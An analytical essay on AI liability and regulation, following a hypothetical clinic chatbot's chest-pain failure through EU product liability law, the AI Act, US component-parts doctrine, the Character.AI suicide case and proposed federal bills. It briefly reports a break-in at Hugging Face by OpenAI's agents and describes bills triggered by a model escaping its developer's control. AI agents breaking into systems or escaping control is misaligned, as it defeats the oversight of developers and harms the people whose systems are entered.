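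The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy, or discrimination on their own. If the chatbot leaked a patient's symptoms to an employer, the patient would have to seek compensation under another law.

### Which companies are liable

The firm is liable as the manufacturer of the finished chatbot, even if the fault is in a component it bought. The laboratory is also liable if a defect in its model made the chatbot defective. The cloud company could be liable on the same basis if its service caused the failure, for example by cutting off the start of long conversations. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

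The clinic is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it over unread overnight messages would fall under national negligence law. The clinic's failure to read them would not reduce what the firm owes the patient.

A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the fault came from the design of the finished product. The laboratory should be able to use this defence when the firm's own instructions suppress a sound model's warnings. A component maker also has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the fault, although member states may remove this second defence for some products.

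Manufacturers stay responsible for software updates within their control, including updates they allow others to supply. The European Union gives the example of a smart television whose maker presents another company's video app as part of the product. If the app later becomes defective, both companies are liable. By the same logic, a firm that accepts automatic updates to the laboratory's model would be liable to patients harmed by a defective update.

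Whoever makes a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the result. Product safety law sets the threshold where it has one. Otherwise, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

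Fine-tuning a general model to judge medical symptoms could well qualify as a substantial modification. If the firm fine-tuned a downloaded copy without the laboratory's involvement, it would take on a manufacturer's liability for the changed model. If it used a fine-tuning service that the laboratory sells, the laboratory has arguably authorized the change and may remain liable. An AI system that keeps learning can also be substantially modified without anyone releasing a new version.

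The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless its supplier acts commercially. A firm that builds a product on an open-weight model supplied non-commercially would therefore be solely liable for the model's defects.

Online marketplaces have the lightest duties. A marketplace that merely connects buyers and sellers is liable only if it leads an average consumer to think that it, or a trader under its control, supplies the product, and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request. A shop that sells the product itself is liable if it misses the same deadline, even if it misled no one. If the toy whose maker the BBC could not trace had harmed a child in the EU, the shop would probably have had to pay. Most model hubs would escape liability because consumers do not buy products through them.

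### Proof when the companies hold the evidence

The patient has a saved conversation and a hospital bill, but the companies hold almost all the other evidence. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require a company to compile a new document from its records, such as a list of earlier chest-pain conversations.

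A court presumes the product was defective if the defendant withholds this evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Once the patient has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused any damage typical of such a defect.

Another presumption, aimed at cases like this one, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The companies can rebut each of these presumptions, and carefully replaying the conversation would be a good way to try.

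These rules reduce the advantage of losing records, but the directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. A patient who sues only the firm may never see the laboratory's safety tests, so a sensible lawyer will sue the laboratory as well.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims, including those against organizations that merely use AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A patient suing the clinic, or a job applicant rejected by a biased system, must therefore rely on other rules, which vary between countries.

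### Who pays first, and who pays in the end

Suppose the patient's loss is €100,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all of it from any liable company, which can then try to recover money from the others under national law. Each company's final cost depends on what caused the failure and whether the liable companies can pay. The table below gives amounts in thousands of euros and assumes that a bankrupt company has neither money nor insurance.

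| Cause of the failure | Who owes the patient | Final cost if the firm can pay | Final cost if the firm is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's instructions | Firm | Firm 100 | Patient 100 |
| The laboratory's model | Firm and laboratory | Laboratory 100 | Laboratory 100 |
| Defects in both, equally to blame | Firm and laboratory | Firm 50, laboratory 50 | Laboratory 100 |
| A non-commercial open-weight model | Firm | Firm 100 | Patient 100 |

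If the laboratory's model caused the harm, the patient may still collect the whole €100,000 from the firm. The firm can reclaim the money from the laboratory, but it might fail while it waits if it has little more than that in the bank.

If the laboratory and the firm are both to blame and the firm goes bankrupt, the laboratory's bill doubles. The laboratory therefore has a reason to check its customers' finances and insurance, but also a reason to avoid small customers. It will also resist sharing the blame. In the replay example where the model and the instructions failed only in combination, the model failed 6 times in 1,000 on its own. The laboratory would argue that its model was sound and the firm's design was at fault. If the court agreed, the bankrupt firm's patient would get nothing from the laboratory. The directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for such victims but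 does not require them to.

A manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim damages from that supplier. This exception does not cover large laboratories. If the clinic firm supplied its chatbot to a large maker of hospital software under such a contract, the larger company could end up paying the full €100,000 for the chatbot's defect. The patient could still sue the clinic firm directly, because no contract can limit a victim's rights. The exception protects start-ups but also weakens their reason to test what they sell.

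### The American rule on component parts

American product liability comes mainly from the states. Under the component-parts doctrine, as courts apply it in Florida, the maker of a part is liable in two situations:

- The part itself was defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in building the part into the product, and this integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

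A company that only sells a non-defective part isn't liable, because it can't know how every customer will use it. In one earlier case, a court found that designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not count as substantial participation.

A laboratory that only sold the clinic firm ordinary access to a non-defective model would probably not be liable. If the laboratory's engineers helped write the chest-pain instructions, it would be easier to sue. The doctrine therefore gives laboratories a reason not to help customers who would benefit from their help.

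### The case against Google

The best-known test of this doctrine in AI is a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that play characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on a language model called LaMDA.

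In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed, including those against Google. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judge wrote that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not make Google a component maker. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialized chips. The judge found these allegations sufficient to support a claim that Google had supplied a component and substantially participated in integrating it into the app.

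The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the app's maker. Google's staff had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to the start-up. The judge contrasted these services with Twitter's standard ones, which the Supreme Court had held were not substantial help to the terrorists who used them. A cloud company that sells the same service to everyone is therefore in a stronger position than Google was.

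Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that later evidence could have undermined the finding on Google's knowledge, for example by showing that Google believed the problems its staff raised had since been fixed.

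No court tested that evidence. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, JURIST, 2026). The case shows that a claim against an upstream company can survive a motion to dismiss, but it does not establish that such a company must pay.

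The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would clarify liability for AI harms. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective design or missing warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly when they substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it. For the clinic chatbot, liability would again depend largely on whether the firm's instructions or fine-tuning counted as a substantial modification.

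States have begun suing AI companies as well. According to Tech Policy Press, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight state attorneys general followed in October, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Courts do not have to divide responsibility between layers in these cases, because OpenAI both develops and runs ChatGPT. The same is true of the suit California filed on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were OpenAI's own and there was no downstream deployer. The suit's central claim, according to Blycha and colleagues, is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

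### Why suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

The strongest evidence on what happens when liability reaches an upstream supplier comes from medicine. In the 1980s an American company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint, and each one contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars in total from selling the polymer for these implants, won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

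DuPont then refused to sell materials for any permanent implant, and other suppliers did the same after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In one industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Many of the others demanded that buyers promise to cover the supplier's losses and prove they had enough insurance and assets to do so.

To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, each narrow category of implant technology produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the comparison predicted, 36 per cent below the expected 1.54. The gap widened as more suppliers left. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had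 better access to foreign suppliers. This makes falling demand for implants a less likely explanation. The suppliers' own innovation in polymers did not fall noticeably, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected material suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo do not isolate the law's effect. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from avoided injuries.

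In their explanation, a supplier first raises its price to cover the expected lawsuits, then leaves the market if buyers won't accept a high enough price. The laboratory with 41 medical customers could face the same choice. It earns $820,000 a year from them. If every customer were bankrupt and the laboratory had to pay $500,000 for each mishandled emergency, its expected bill would be $1,025,000. The extra training would cost $150,000 and cut this bill to $615,000, leaving a profit of $55,000. Liability would then work as intended, because the laboratory would buy the training. But legal costs of $45,000 per incident would eliminate the profit, and the laboratory would do better to stop serving clinics.

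Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI, because its harms are hard to predict and many of its start-ups would go bankrupt if they faced large claims. But DuPont had little control over the design of the jaw implant, whereas a laboratory's training shapes almost everything a chatbot writes. Exempting laboratories as fully as Congress exempted polymer suppliers would protect some companies that could have prevented the harm at little expense. Letting courts quickly dismiss claims against suppliers of sound models would address DuPont's problem with less harm to safety.

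Liability also has better effects when it falls on the maker of the finished product. In a later study of medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo find that lawsuits led firms to introduce fewer new devices but seem to have led them to develop safer ones.

### What damages leave undone

Damages, like fines, usually leave the product on sale, and the directive would not close down a clinic firm that could afford its claims. Compensation also comes late. Garcia's case took 15 months to reach an outline settlement, which is fast compared with DuPont's ten years. Under the directive, victims have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Meanwhile, the chatbot could keep advising other patients.

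The company that pays may also pass the cost on. A laboratory with enough bargaining power can make its customers promise to cover its losses, even losses that its own model causes. That promise is worth little if the customer can't afford to keep it, but a promise from a hospital chain could remove much of the laboratory's reason to improve the model.

Insurance can have a similar effect if, as Shavell warned, the insurer can't observe a firm's precautions. Full cover for the clinic firm's 5 per cent risk of a $500,000 loss would cost at least $25,000 a year. The firm would pay for its $4,000 checks only if they lowered its premium by more than $4,000. The checks reduce the expected loss by enough for an insurer to offer a $10,000 discount if it can observe them.

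Supporters of liability can point out that courts do more than award money. They can also issue injunctions, which are orders to stop or change a practice. Garcia's lawsuit sought to restrict the app's distribution as well as obtain damages, but it settled before the court issued any such order. In the United States, a company may also oppose an injunction against its chatbot on free-speech grounds. The Florida judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, but other courts may decide differently.

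Lawsuits can also change a product before any judgment. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. The lawsuits probably contributed, although the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children. Regulators can order recalls without waiting for a damages case, and retailers can act even sooner, as they did with the AI toys in 2026.

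Insurers may come closest to withdrawing an authorization. After the jaw-implant cases, a company without enough insurance could not buy materials from many of the remaining suppliers, however good its implants were. If laboratories required similar coverage from medical customers, an insurer could put the clinic firm out of business by refusing to renew its policy. But the insurer would be watching for claims it might have to pay, so it would have much less reason to act over a privacy breach that the policy did not cover.

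## What can EU regulators withdraw, and from whom?

Unlike product liability law, the EU's AI Act lets public authorities take a dangerous chatbot off the market. It also requires the companies involved to act before an authority does. But the Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the part that matters most for a clinic chatbot.

### Which rules apply now

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices and software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models have separate rules. The law that changed the timetable, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act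 Update* (2026) and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) set out most of the resulting dates:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | Since February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
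| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The clinic chatbot is probably a medical device, so its makers have until August 2028 to comply. If regulators treated it as an emergency triage system, which is one of the listed uses, the duties could start in December 2027.

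The high-risk duties will apply to products already on sale only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A firm that launches its chatbot in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. It would also have a reason not to switch to a safer underlying model, because the switch might count as a significant change.

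The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left the authorities' powers in place. The main power to act against dangerous AI systems starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, an online edition of the Act, says this power covers high-risk systems, banned systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. Until the high-risk duties begin, authorities can probably use it only against the last two. They could act against a risky chatbot that posed as a human nurse, but to act on bad advice about chest pain they would need medical-device law, which already lets regulators recall unsafe devices.

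### Who must act after a harm

The Act divides the deployer's role between two organizations. The twelve-person firm is the "provider" of the chatbot because it sells it under its own name, and the clinic is the "deployer" because it uses the chatbot on patients. Once the high-risk duties begin, both will have to act after the chest-pain incident.

The clinic has to stop using the system first. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an organization must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may endanger people even when used as instructed. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If someone has died or suffered serious harm to their health, it must report the incident immediately. The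 clinic must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and those logs would help a tester replay the conversation.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authority and any body that certified the product. Withdrawal here means stopping further supply, and switching off a hosted chatbot would count as a recall.

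If the firm does too little, the authority can evaluate the system and order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it, as the European Commission's *Article 79* describes. The firm has at most 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the product. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the other member states must take similar action. For medical devices, the equivalent procedures in device law take precedence.

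The authority can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. It can order whatever measures will remove the risk, which could include restrictions or a recall. This is useful when components that work properly on their own fail in combination, because the authority does not have to prove that anyone was careless before it stops the system.

Some failings are much easier to prove. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists a missing safety mark, a missing registration and unavailable technical documents, among others. If the firm does not fix such a failing by a set date, the authority can restrict or ban the product. As with FedRAMP's test email, the authority can check for these failings without explaining why a chatbot gave bad advice.

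Separately, if the notified body that certified a system finds that it no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal. For a medical chatbot, the body that certifies the device will check the AI requirements at the same time. But among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems currently go to a notified body. The maker of a hiring tool generally assesses its own product, so there is no certificate to withdraw.

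A firm that breaks the high-risk duties can also be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. If the clinic firm had a turnover of €1 million, the fine would be at most €30,000, far less than the profit it would lose if it could no longer sell the chatbot.

All these measures apply to a product. The Act doesn't create a general licence to make AI, so an authority has no such licence to take from a company, and the firm's owners could lose one chatbot and start work on another. The new chatbot would need its own assessment, which gives some protection against a start-up that closes and reopens under another name.

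### What the Commission can do to a model

The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) calls the Act's enforcement a hybrid, in which national authorities mostly supervise AI systems and the Commission supervises general-purpose models. *Article 93* (European Commission) allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case.

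Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, the only stated test for requesting a withdrawal, the more severe step, is that it be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality should make the Commission try milder measures first.

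Although the text uses the word "requests", a developer that refuses one can be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. A laboratory with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. It might still prefer the fine if the model earned more than that in Europe, though few large companies would want to defy the Commission openly.

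The Commission can also supervise some finished products. The Omnibus gives its AI Office sole charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. This covers ChatGPT, but a developer's own medical device would stay with the national authorities. For the products it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, order a recall, and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these products can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

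Nothing made public by early December 2026 suggests that the Commission has used its four-month-old powers to restrict or recall a model or fine its provider. A possible first case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

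Staffing may be one reason for the slow start. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. National authorities were further behind. 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was the previous August.

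### How duties pass from one company to another

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system.
- It gives another system, such as a general-purpose assistant, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system. If the clinic firm took a laboratory's ready-made assistant and sold it as a symptom checker, the firm would be responsible for it as if it had built the whole product.

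A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment to stay in use. A firm can avoid repeating the whole process by describing future changes in its original application. For example, it might promise to adopt each new version of the laboratory's model only after the chatbot passes the same chest-pain tests. The firm can't keep that promise if the laboratory replaces the model without warning, so it needs a contract that guarantees notice.

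The test for general-purpose models is cruder. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning usually takes little computation, so the clinic firm would probably use less than a thirtieth of that amount. Developers often keep their training figures secret, in which case the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold.

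Computing power is easy to count but a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Supporters of the threshold can reply that a lower one would burden thousands of small firms with paperwork about models they barely changed. They can also point out that the clinic firm remains responsible for its finished chatbot, however little computing it used. This reply works for high-risk products, but less well for a modified model that someone uploads to a hub for others to download, because there may be no finished product to assess.

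The new provider needs information from the original one to meet its responsibilities. The Omnibus therefore specifies that when another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. Companies that supply an AI model or other component for a high-risk system must also set out in a written agreement what information and help they will provide. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking either duty, but both duties are in the postponed part of the Act. Developers of general-purpose models already have a separate duty to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to the companies that build on them, with exceptions for some open-source models.

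### Whose authorization is at risk in the chest-pain incident

If the high-risk duties were already in force, the four versions of the incident would lead to these results:

| Cause | What authorities could take away |
|---|---|
| The firm's instructions switch off a sound model's warnings | The firm's chatbot and its certificate |
| The model plays down chest pain after a recent meal | The chatbots of all 41 firms, and possibly the model |
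| The cloud company ignores complaints about lost messages | The firm's chatbot and its certificate |
| Sound parts fail in combination | The firm's chatbot |

The firm is exposed in every case because the Act regulates the finished system. This is fair when the firm's own instructions caused the failure. It is at least practical when the parts failed together, because the firm is best placed to change how they interact.

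This works less well when the model is at fault. Authorities would have to deal with 41 products, perhaps in several countries, while the laboratory could keep supplying the model for new ones. The Commission could act against the model itself, but bad medical advice does not automatically mean that the laboratory has breached its duties. If the laboratory knew about the fault and left it out of its documentation, the Commission would have a clear case. If it did not know, the Commission would probably have to argue that the fault was a systemic risk. The Act defines that term to include harm to public health that can spread widely through the supply chain, but the definition focuses on the most capable models.

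The cloud company is the least exposed, because the Act has no separate role for a business that merely hosts a model. It may have to sign an agreement with the firm as a supplier, and it could be fined if it does not, but it has no certificate for regulators to withdraw. Under the reporting rules, though, the nine clinics that complained only to the cloud company would also have had to warn the firm and the authority as soon as they had reason to think patients were at risk. The firm might then have fixed the fault before the fatal conversation.

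### Can a developer exclude risky uses?

A company does not have to give a new provider documents or cooperation if it has clearly stated that its system must not become a high-risk one. It could therefore add one sentence to its terms of use and avoid the cost of supporting medical customers while still collecting their fees. The exception applies whether or not the company enforces its rule, and a rule alone may not prevent the use it prohibits. Several toys, for example, reportedly used Google's models despite its ban on products for under-18s.

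The exception has a reasonable defense. A laboratory that never tested its assistant for medical use may have little useful evidence to hand over. If the law required it to support every use a customer invents, it might refuse small customers, as chemical companies refused to supply implant makers. With a clear exclusion, the firm also knows that it needs another supplier.

The exception is also limited to companies that supply a finished AI system, such as a ready-made assistant. The clinic firm built its own product on a hosted model, so the separate rule on written agreements would apply, and that rule has no such exception. But if the laboratory offers only standard terms that forbid medical use, a firm of twelve people can't make it negotiate. The firm may be tempted to build the chatbot anyway and hope that nobody checks. The EU could discourage this by limiting the exception to companies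 that make a reasonable effort to find and stop forbidden uses.

### Documents that the firm cannot check

The firm is in a weak position even if the laboratory cooperates. It must show that its whole chatbot is safe, including the laboratory's model, but it may never see the model's training data or internal tests, and the Act protects the laboratory's trade secrets. If the laboratory's documents overstate how well the model handles emergencies, the firm may repeat the error in its own application. If the chatbot then fails, the firm can lose its certificate. The laboratory risks a fine for the misleading documents but can probably keep its model on the market.

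The firm doesn't have to take the documents on trust, because it can test the finished chatbot. A firm that skipped obvious tests would deserve little sympathy, but a small firm can test only for the faults it thinks of. If the model fails only when a patient mentions a recent meal, twenty ordinary conversations about chest pain would not reveal the fault. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also now complain to the AI Office about inadequate documentation. This is useful, but the firm could not complain about the missing warning until it had discovered the fault itself.

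## Whom would American bills and Chinese rules shut down?

In the EU, the clinic firm could lose its product in all four versions of the chest-pain incident, but the main AI safety bills before the US Congress would not affect it in any of them. The bills would let the federal government stop the most powerful models, mainly over dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and leave ordinary products to existing regulators and the states. China requires one approval for models and a lighter one for applications built on them.

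### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on such a model, its release, or its use inside the company. To do so, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines narrowly. The model must threaten to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The danger must also arise in one of three ways:

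- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapon, or a cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Bad advice about chest pain does not fit. Even if the same fault killed 60 patients at 40 clinics, the deaths would be separate incidents, and none would involve a weapon, a crime or an escape.

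An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order comes first.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days.
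4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

During the provisional stage, the department that issued the order also judges it. If a provisional order expires and no final order follows, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. This gives the department a lot of power over a company's main product, but the Secretary can't repeat a provisional order on the same facts, and every order must state what would end it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could then no longer use that risk to justify an order like the June export-control order, though they could still give another reason.

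Unless it stated otherwise, an order would also cover copies of the model that other companies have fine-tuned or merged with other models. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. The laboratory has to cut off the clinic firm's access if the firm rents a suspended model. If the firm instead downloaded an open-weight copy a year earlier and runs it alone, the firm could argue that the order does not bind it, even though its copy is just as dangerous.

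Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A laboratory that earns $1 billion a year from a model makes about $2.7 million a day, so it would lose money by keeping the model running. One that earns $10 billion a year makes about $27 million a day and might still profit. For a company of that size, the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for people who willfully break an order is probably a more effective threat.

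The bill also creates a licence for auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor to assess their safety measures. The government would have to revoke the auditor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The auditor could keep its licence by proving that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is close to the control rule, since the auditor answers for its own work and not for the developer's. Revocation is the main threat an auditor would face, because the bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

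Trahan put forward a revision in November 2026 that provides for ordered corrections, civil penalties and court orders.

### Three other ways to stop a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require the most powerful AI models to have a "kill switch" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). They introduced it days after news of the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, and one of the department's agencies would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

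Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

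Two Democratic sponsors and one Republican presented an outline of the newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes a "targeted emergency authority" along with mandatory safety plans and incident reports.

| Proposal | Whom it targets | What triggers action | What the government could do |
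|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Companies that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict the model |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Companies and models that an agency selects | An emergency, such as loss of control | Order a shutdown or limits, and fine up to $20 million a day for defiance |
| | | No kill switch | Fine up to $2 million a day |
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Block its release |
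| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier developers | Serious and immediate danger | Stop the model, and impose civil penalties |

The other three proposals are vaguer than the FRONTIER Act about a company's rights. The Senate draft would let a developer go to federal court, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process. The Lieu–Moran bill would leave much to the agency's rules. A developer can't prepare for a shutdown without knowing what evidence would justify one, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes several of the emergency powers proposed in November, including some recommended in California, for not defining what would trigger them.

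None of these proposals would require a licence to develop or release a model, although earlier ones would have. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Their 2025 bill would instead require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before release. It leaves licensing to a later plan, with recommendations based on the test results. A 2024 bill before the U.S. Congress would have put chips and rented computing under federal oversight along with frontier models, so it also covered platform providers.

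None of the four current proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

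### What states ask of deployers

Until Congress acts, and perhaps afterwards, the clinic firm and its customers are subject mainly to federal medical-device rules and state law. Three state laws suggest what they could lose.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. The chatbot must display a notice throughout the chat that AI is producing the messages, and it must explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments are exempt, as are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. The state enforces the rule through clinic licensing, so the clinic has more to lose than the AI firm. A chatbot that meets the notice requirement could still give dangerous advice, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday.

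Texas goes further in one respect, by putting deployers' licences at risk. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, and bars developers and deployers from building or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. The state attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. If a licensed business or professional is then found to have broken the law, the attorney general can recommend further action, and the agency that issued the licence may suspend or revoke it. But an honest mistake about chest pain would not meet the ban's requirement of intent.

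Since August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A ban like this needs no replay test, because the state only has to show what the company offered. It also penalizes careful companies as much as careless ones.

### Should Washington stop at the developers?

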